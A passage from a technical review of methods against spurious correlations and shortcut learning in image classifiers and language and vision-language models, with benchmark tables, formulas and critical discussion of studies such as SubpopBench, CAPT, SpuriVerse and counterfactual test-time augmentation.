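In SubpopBench, ERM had the same tuning budget as the other methods, but the training recipe could be improved. In *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025), To, Wilson and colleagues trained ERM for longer and augmented image data more heavily, with random cropping, resizing and flipping. This raised ERM's worst-group accuracy on CheXpert from 41.7% to 75.6%. Just Train Twice had reached 60.4% and DFR 75.8% in SubpopBench, so the largest gains in that benchmark were over a weak baseline. The other methods might also improve with the new recipe, but To and colleagues did not rerun them.

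Better training doesn't remove every shortcut. ERM's score on Waterbirds rose from 69.1% to 77.9%, still well below the scores of methods that rebalance the groups. Its score rose from 57.6% to 66.5% on CelebA, hardly changed on MultiNLI, and fell by about two points on MetaShift and NICO++.

In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) also started with a thorough search for a good ERM model. They then tested whether methods including group DRO and DFR could narrow accuracy gaps on seven image datasets without a loss for any group. Most methods designed for this purpose did not clearly beat the tuned ERM model, while data augmentation often improved both accuracy and equality. The choice of optimiser, learning rate and pretrained weights mattered more than the network's depth or the batch size.

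Tan and colleagues compared accuracy between values of an attribute, such as men and women, instead of between combinations of attribute and label. A model could be equally accurate for men and women overall and still fail on blond men. Their results therefore support using stronger baselines but don't directly measure reliance on a shortcut.

Worst-group accuracy also depends on the starting network. Yang and colleagues found that it rose consistently with larger and more varied pretraining datasets. LaBonte and colleagues tested pretrained networks with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters, and larger ones generally did better on the worst group if the classes were suitably balanced. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, more parameters made no difference or lowered worst-group accuracy. In the 2020 experiments by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, larger networks relied more on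 the shortcut, but that result doesn't hold for every pretrained network.

### Which benchmarks test reliance on a shortcut

A method's average score is hard to interpret if the benchmarks measure different things. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared the worst-group accuracies published with SubpopBench. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and those on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second-worst on NICO++.

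That reversal depends partly on which of SubpopBench's results one uses. In the tests without group labels, DFR had the highest score on NICO++. Several methods scored exactly 25.0% or 33.3% on this dataset with no variation between runs, which suggests that the worst group has only a few test images, so the disagreement between the two benchmarks may be partly noise.

Bell and colleagues propose three tests of whether a benchmark is useful for comparing methods:

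- ERM failure: an ERM model should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its group accuracies.
- Discriminative power: different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of their worst-group accuracies.
- Convergent validity: a benchmark should rank methods similarly to other benchmarks that are difficult for the same reason.

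The third test needs a measure of how much of the difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They train one model with ERM and another with a loss that gives small groups more weight, then compare how well the two predict the labels $Y_{\text{wg}}$ of the worst test group from its inputs $X_{\text{wg}}$:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{wg}} \mid X_{\text{wg}},\, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_{\text{wg}} \mid X_{\text{wg}},\, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

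A high $K$ means the reweighted model explains the worst group much better. If $K$ is near zero, reweighting makes little difference, either because ERM does not use the spurious feature or because something else makes the group hard. On modified versions of Waterbirds, $K$ rose when the correlation was stronger or the birds were harder to see, and fell when noise obscured the backgrounds.

In the table, convergent validity measures how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in $K$ grows. Higher values are better in the last three columns.

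| Benchmark | $K$ | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet backgrounds | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

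The ImageNet background benchmark failed all three tests. ERM did about equally well on all the benchmark's groups, and the methods got nearly the same scores. SubpopBench's version has no background labels and leaves out the background gap, so this doesn't discredit the original Backgrounds Challenge.

MultiNLI failed only the third test. Its groups differ in difficulty and the methods differ in their scores, but the spurious correlation does not seem to be the main reason. This fits the conjecture that negation is too rare in the dataset to be a dominant shortcut.

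For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues suggest calculating $K$ and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. On eight datasets, they compared this rule with always using group DRO, the method with the best average over all benchmarks. The rule did better on six, but its mean gain was only about 0.3 points. It also requires group labels for the reweighted model.

### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

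Worst-group accuracy measures how often a model recognises the members of a group, but not the model's precision, which is the share of examples given a label that really have it. As worst-group accuracy rose across SubpopBench's models, so did average accuracy over equally weighted groups, but worst-case precision fell.

In CelebA's training set, for example, only 2% of the men are blond. A classifier that is right for 90% of blond men and 90% of other men would have a worst-group accuracy of 90%, but only 16% of the men it calls blond would be blond. A classifier that is right for 50% of blond men and 99% of other men would have a worst-group accuracy of only 50%, but about half of the men it calls blond would be blond. Yang and colleagues warn that this trade-off matters in medical diagnosis, where low precision means many false alarms.

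Uncertainty estimates can also fail for one group while looking reliable overall. In conformal prediction, a model returns a set of possible labels that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The method assigns each candidate label a score $s(x, y)$ that is higher when the label looks less likely. It then includes every label whose score is below a threshold $\hat{q}$:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : s(x, y) \le \hat{q}\,\}$$

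The developer sets $\hat{q}$ on labelled calibration data so that about 90% of the true labels score below it. This ensures about 90% coverage on average over all images. In Waterbirds with the training proportions, waterbirds on land make up about 2.5% of the images after class balancing. If the prediction sets cover 91% of all other images, they can cover only 51% of waterbirds on land and still reach 90% overall.

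In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) found that with an ordinary classifier on CLIP features, the prediction sets contained the right label for 89% of all test images but only 51% of those in the worst group. Choosing a separate threshold for each group raised the worst group's coverage to 85% without retraining. DFR also reached 85%, with a single threshold.

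One study compared ordinary training (ERM) with four robust training methods on Waterbirds and CelebA, using four pretrained networks. The choice of training method changed worst-group coverage by up to 36 points when all groups shared one threshold, but by at most 2.4 points when each group had its own.

The higher coverage came with larger sets. On the CLIP features, the average set for the worst group grew from 1.08 to 1.28 labels, and a set that contains both "waterbird" and "landbird" is always right but gives the user no information. Better training still helps, since the best robust method gave the worst group smaller sets than ERM in five of six comparisons. Using a separate threshold for each group also requires knowing the background of every test image. Octadion and colleagues could usually predict the background well enough from the features, losing no more than two points of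 coverage in 30 of 34 cases.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, used the same kind of information to correct a model's predictions directly. Their task was to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, where the shortcut is a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. If 75% of training patients with a drain have the disease, a model will learn to give high scores to anyone with a drain. To remove this effect, they convert each score $r$ from the disease rate $\pi_g$ in the patient's group to a common rate $\pi^*$. In terms of odds, the new score $r'$ is given by:

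$$\frac{r'}{1-r'} = \frac{r}{1-r} \cdot \frac{1-\pi_g}{\pi_g} \cdot \frac{\pi^*}{1-\pi^*}$$

With $\pi^* = 0.5$, a score of 0.75 for a patient with a drain becomes 0.5 if 75% of patients with drains are ill. A score of 0.25 for a patient without a drain also becomes 0.5 if 25% of patients without drains are ill. In both cases, the original score reflected only whether the patient had a drain.

They fitted a separate correction for each group on validation data and measured the result by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. The corrections raised an ordinary network's AUROC from 0.23, far worse than guessing, to 0.73 for ill patients without a drain and healthy patients with one. For patients who follow the correlation between drains and illness, AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.73. The harmonic mean of the two corrected AUROCs was 0.73, compared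 with 0.56 for DFR.

The network must therefore have learned something about the disease itself, and recalibration recovered it without retraining. But the test set had only 100 images, and Kina and Petersen's method requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. Most two-stage methods don't need this information after training.

### The case for the specialised methods

An average over all benchmarks includes many problems that these methods were never meant to solve. The gains are much more consistent when the shortcut is strong and the training set contains exceptions to it. In SubpopBench's tests without group labels, DFR beat ERM by 20 points on Waterbirds, 16 on CelebA and 11 on CXRMultisite. Classifier retraining, which doesn't have DFR's likely advantage on Waterbirds, still gained 7, 12 and 12 points on the same datasets.

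The evidence for gains over ordinary training is stronger when methods use group labels. In *Simple data balancing*, group DRO beat a carefully tuned ERM baseline by 7 points on average, and deleting examples until the groups were equal in size gained 5.3 points. Bell and colleagues also found that classifier retraining, resampling, reweighting and group DRO scored high with relatively little variation between benchmarks. These results support rebalancing and refitting more than they support the guesses that Just Train Twice makes from a first model's errors.

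To and colleagues provide evidence that a second stage can help even after better ordinary training. They freeze the features of an ERM network and replace its last layer with 15 classifiers, trained one after another on random class-balanced samples of the validation data. Each classifier learns one typical point, or prototype, for each class and assigns an image to the nearest one. To make the classifiers use different features, a penalty discourages prototypes of the same class from pointing in similar directions:

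$$L_{\text{similarity}} = \sum_{k} \sum_{i \ne j} \frac{\big|\langle p_i^{(k)}, p_j^{(k)} \rangle\big|}{n\,d}$$

Here $p_i^{(k)}$ is the $i$th classifier's prototype for class $k$, $n$ is the number of classifiers so far and $d$ is the number of features. The final prediction averages the probabilities from all 15 classifiers. The table compares the stronger ERM baseline with the same network after this second stage, which used no group labels for training.

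| Dataset | Stronger ERM, worst group | With 15 prototype classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 77.9% | 94.1% |
| CelebA | 66.5% | 84.6% |
| CivilComments | 69.4% | 68.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.5% | 70.9% |
| MetaShift | 80.0% | 83.6% |
| CheXpert | 75.6% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet backgrounds | 86.4% | 88.1% |
| NICO++ | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Living17 | 53.3% | 63.0% |

The Waterbirds gain again depends on a validation set with balanced backgrounds. CelebA is a fairer test because blond men are rare in its validation set too, but class balancing may account for much of the gain there. Class resampling alone reached 82.9% in the 2021 comparison, although it was tuned with group labels. To and colleagues also describe tuning by worst-group validation accuracy, so some of their scores may depend on group labels.

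The most surprising gains are on datasets where test attributes are missing from training, since SubpopBench found no benefit from refitting the classifier there. The 17-point gain on NICO++ could reflect only a few images, because its scores are coarse. Living17, which tests 17 broad classes on subtypes that don't appear in training, is better evidence. The gain there was almost 10 points, several times the variation between runs.

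## Retraining language and vision-language models on changed data

The methods so far assume a fixed list of labels and a training set that the developer can change. Even the results on MultiNLI and CivilComments came mostly from BERT, a 2018 language model, fine-tuned as a classifier with two or three labels. Newer language models, and vision-language models that answer questions about images, learn from huge collections of web data and can give any answer. Their shortcuts may come from this pretraining data, which a developer who only fine-tunes the model can't reweight. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that annotating every spurious feature in so much data is impractical. Without a fixed set of labels, there is also no list of groups to balance.

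The developer can still change the much smaller dataset used for fine-tuning.

### Replacing events with random letters

A model trained on a lot of text about smoking and cancer may answer a logic question about them from memory instead of using the facts in the question. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) prevent this by hiding what the question is about. They used two datasets in which each question has two possible answers. PrOntoQA questions list facts such as "every cat is a feline", and the model must decide whether a statement is true. CLadder questions describe causes and probabilities, and the model must decide, for example, whether one event makes another more likely.

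Each dataset has a test set with sensible events, one with events swapped to defy common sense, and one with made-up words. On PrOntoQA, GPT-4o (2024, size unpublished) scored 85.0% with sensible events, 67.0% with swapped events and 78.3% with made-up words. Asking it to reason step by step raised the score on swapped events to 80.3%. On CLadder, it scored about 56% on all three sets without step-by-step reasoning, and so showed little sign of using a shortcut.

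Causality-aware post-training (CAPT) has five steps:

1. Give GPT-4o-mini, a smaller 2024 model, a question and its worked solution, along with two or three examples corrected by a person. It replaces each event with a numbered placeholder.
2. Check automatically that it has replaced every event, and repeat the first step if not.
3. Assign a random capital letter to each placeholder.
4. Fine-tune the model on the rewritten questions, reasoning and answers.
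5. Rewrite each test question in the same way before the model answers it.

For example, in one question an alarm rings 51% of the time if the husband sets it and 42% if he doesn't. In the rewritten question, the probability of $C = 1$ is 51% when $A = 1$ and 42% when $A = 0$. The model can still infer that $A$ makes $C$ more likely, but it can't use prior knowledge about husbands or alarms.

Gui and Ji fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 2024 model with 3 billion parameters, on questions with sensible events. The table shows its accuracy after training on both reasoning and answers.

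| Training data | PrOntoQA, sensible | PrOntoQA, swapped | PrOntoQA, made-up | CLadder, sensible | CLadder, swapped | CLadder, made-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 original examples | 99.5% | 70.8% | 79.0% | 68.0% | 68.9% | 62.7% |
| 100 rewritten examples | 87.5% | 82.5% | 81.0% | 76.0% | 78.0% | 69.4% |
| 90% of the data, original | 100.0% | 74.0% | 83.8% | 95.4% | 95.7% | 88.1% |
| 90% of the data, rewritten | 99.5% | 93.0% | 96.8% | 93.1% | 94.6% | 88.6% |

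With 100 examples, rewriting raised accuracy on swapped events by 12 points on PrOntoQA and 9 on CLadder. It also lowered accuracy on PrOntoQA's sensible questions by 12 points. Gui and Ji say such losses are no more than 3%, but on PrOntoQA this is true only with 90% of the data.

On PrOntoQA, adding more data was no substitute for rewriting, probably because none of the extra examples went against common sense. On CLadder, ordinary fine-tuning matched rewriting once it had enough data, so the main benefit of rewriting there is that the model needs fewer examples.

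With 100 rewritten examples, the small model also beat GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning on both sets of swapped events, though not on CLadder's made-up words, where GPT-4o scored 72.4%. But the small model needs GPT-4o-mini to rewrite every test question.

The theory behind the method is weaker than the experiments. It describes a question $X$ as a combination of events $e$ and a logical structure $s$, and assumes that the answer $Y$ depends only on the structure:

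$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{e,s} P(Y \mid s)\, P(s \mid X)\, P(e \mid X, s)$$

Gui and Ji attribute the bias to the last factor. But for any given structure, the probabilities of the events add up to 1, so this factor disappears from the sum whatever its values are. The bias must come from imperfect learning, which the formula leaves out.

The letters need to be random. When Gui and Ji assigned them in alphabetical order, accuracy rose faster at first but ended up much lower, presumably because the order became a new shortcut.

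CAPT also requires the developer to know that the names of the events are irrelevant. They are irrelevant by design in a logic exercise, but the answer to a medical question may depend on which disease it names.

### Fine-tuning on a strong model's errors

Removing a shortcut from a photograph is harder when you don't know what the shortcut is. To find shortcuts, Yang, Lee and colleagues started from a model's errors, as Just Train Twice does. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious feature might explain, and two of the researchers kept 194 of these. In one example, a model is shown a person with an umbrella in sunshine and answers that it is raining.

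For each of the 194 questions, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. The researchers kept a question if the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max. The SpuriVerse benchmark consists of the 124 questions that passed and their misleading pictures.

A 30-point gap is a difference of only three pictures out of ten. If the feature had no effect and three models were each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, at least one would show such a gap by chance on about 30% of questions. The actual pass rate was 64%, so most of the correlations are probably real, but some may not be.

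The researchers tested 15 models released between 2023 and April 2025, including open models with up to 90 billion parameters and closed models of unpublished size, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. The models scored between 23.4% and 51.5% on the generated pictures with the misleading feature, where guessing would score 40.7%. They scored between 64.0% and 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The scores on the generated pictures are low partly because the selection favoured questions that models get wrong, and the results may not apply to models released since.

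Yang, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters, 2024) and Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion, January 2025). They trained on about 70% of the correlations, used 10% for validation and tested on the remaining 20%, so none of the test correlations appeared in training. The table shows accuracy averaged over five such splits.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, unseen correlations | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, unseen correlations | Qwen, ordinary questions |
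|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original misleading images | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated misleading images | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated misleading images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Fine-tuning on the generated images roughly doubled accuracy on unseen correlations but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 17 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen. Adding ordinary questions to the training data recovered only about half of this loss and reduced the gain on unseen correlations by 9 to 14 points. Warning the models about spurious features in the prompt helped less, raising Qwen's accuracy from 37.9% to 51.6% in a separate test, but it changed accuracy on ordinary questions by less than two points for each of the three models tested.

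Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that the models learned to attend to the whole scene. The models may instead have learned to avoid the answer suggested by the most noticeable cue, since that answer was wrong in every misleading image they trained on. This new shortcut, the reverse of the old one, would help on unseen correlations but hurt on ordinary questions. Training on matched pairs of images, with and without the misleading feature, would discourage it. The researchers had already generated such pairs but fine-tuned only on the misleading half.

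### Learning from a weaker model's labels

In weak-to-strong training, a strong pretrained model (the student) learns from labels produced by a weaker one (the teacher). Researchers use it to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) examines what happens if the teacher has learned a shortcut.

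The result depends on the share of minority examples in two datasets: the teacher's labelled training data, $\eta_\ell$, and the unlabelled data that the teacher labels for the student, $\eta_u$. The analysis covers linear models on fixed features. If the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways and there is plenty of unlabelled data, its formulas for the expected errors simplify to

$$\text{teacher} \propto p + m(\eta_t - \eta_\ell)^2, \qquad \text{student} \propto 1 + m(\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2$$

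Here $\eta_t$ is the minority share in the test data, $p$ is the number of dimensions the teacher uses to represent the groups, and $m$ measures how far apart the groups are in that representation. The table gives the errors for $p = 2$, $m = 20$ and balanced test data.

| Minority share in the teacher's data | Minority share in the student's data | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
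| 5% | 5% | 6.05 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 50% | 6.05 | 5.05 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 5% | 2.00 | 5.05 |

The student does best when the two shares match, even if both are heavily imbalanced. Balancing only the student's data removes most of its advantage over a biased teacher, probably because the teacher's labels are least reliable for minority examples and a balanced dataset contains more of those examples. In the last row, the student is worse than its teacher. The student also gains less if it represents the groups much as the teacher does.

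Liu, Dong and Lei tested these predictions on Waterbirds, ImageNet-9 and two other image datasets. They used five image networks dating from 2016 to 2023, with roughly 12 million to 300 million parameters, and trained only the final classifier, keeping the features fixed. With a biased teacher, the student's average gain was positive on all four datasets when the student's data had the same imbalance as the teacher's. The gain shrank as the student's data became more balanced. With a teacher trained on balanced data, the gain rose with the share of minority examples in the student's data.

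They then added a second round, which needs no group labels. The student retrains on the examples it is most confident about, still using the teacher's labels. The loss is the generalised cross-entropy from Learning from Failure, which limits the influence of wrong labels.

This is almost the opposite of Just Train Twice, because it drops hard examples instead of repeating them. Dropping them makes sense here because the labels come from the teacher, which is often wrong about exceptions. When the teacher is biased and the student's data is balanced, the selection also tends to remove minority examples, which brings the two shares closer together.

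The second round improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. Worst-group accuracy rose by an average of 21% on Waterbirds, 4% on a face dataset and 8% on a cat-and-dog dataset. These gains are relative, so 21% would raise a score of 60% to about 73%. For biased teachers on Waterbirds, retraining on all the examples instead of only the high-confidence ones lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 points, and replacing the generalised loss with ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by 2.4 points.

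None of these experiments used a language model or retrained a whole network, so they don't show whether a large model fine-tuned on a weaker model's answers would behave the same way.

### Averaging over edits at test time

Researchers can also leave the training data alone. Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, switch off selected neurons in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, change neither the data nor the weights. They edit each test input so that it shows every possible value of the shortcut in turn, then average the model's predictions:

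$$f(x) = \sum_s w_s(x)\, M(x_s)$$

where $x_s$ is the input edited to have shortcut value $s$, $M$ is the model's predicted probability and the weights $w_s$ add up to 1. In one task, the model decides from a biography whether someone is an attorney or a paralegal, and gender is the shortcut. In its training data, 95% of the attorneys are men and 95% of the paralegals are women.

Suppose a biography's content, apart from gender, implies an 80% chance that the person is a paralegal. A model that has learned the training data perfectly gives 17% for the male version and 99% for the female one. The equally weighted average is 58%, which is too low, but Matton and colleagues prove that equal weights still rank the biographies correctly if the edits change only the shortcut and the content is independent of gender within each occupation. To recover the 80%, each version needs a weight equal to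 the probability of that gender given the rest of the biography, which is 23% for a man and 77% for a woman.

The developer can't observe these weights directly, so the method estimates them from the probability that the language model assigns to each edited text. If any of three checks on the estimates fails, the method uses equal weights instead.

The researchers tested six models: Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion parameters, 2024), Mistral 7B v0.3 and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo (both 2024), and Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion, 2025). In a second task, the model judges whether a maths solution is correct, and the shortcut is a sentence giving the user's opinion. They fine-tuned the models on data where the shortcut matched the label in 95% of examples, then tested them on data with the correlation reversed. The table shows the average AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Balanced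 training means fine-tuning on data where the shortcut doesn't predict the label.

| Task | Fine-tuned on | No edits | Averaged over edits | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Whole text | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupation | Answer only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Maths | Whole text | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Maths | Answer only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |

Averaging came close to balanced training on the occupation task and did slightly better on maths when the models learned to predict the whole text, but balanced training reached an accuracy of only 57% in that case. When the models learned to predict only the answer, balanced training reached 72% on maths, compared with 52% for averaging. When the shortcut was weaker (75%) and the models again learned to predict only the answer, averaging matched balanced training on maths (79.6% compared with 79.0%) but did worse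 on occupation (88.6% compared with 94.7%).

The occupation test may favour the method, because Claude Opus made the gender edits for both the method and the test set. The original test biographies included only 48 male paralegals and 48 female attorneys, but the reversed test needed 276 of each, so about 456 of its 582 biographies were edited versions. Averaging also lowers scores when the shortcut still works. On maths questions with the same correlation as in training, the unedited models trained on the whole text scored 0.961, and averaging scored 0.725.

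The developer has to know the shortcut and all its values, as with the edits in CAPT, and has to run the model once for each value. But the method also works on shortcuts that a model had before fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, the six models often agreed with the user's opinion of a maths solution, and they judged only 28% of the solutions correctly when that opinion was usually wrong. Averaging over the possible opinions raised this to 57%, which is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing.
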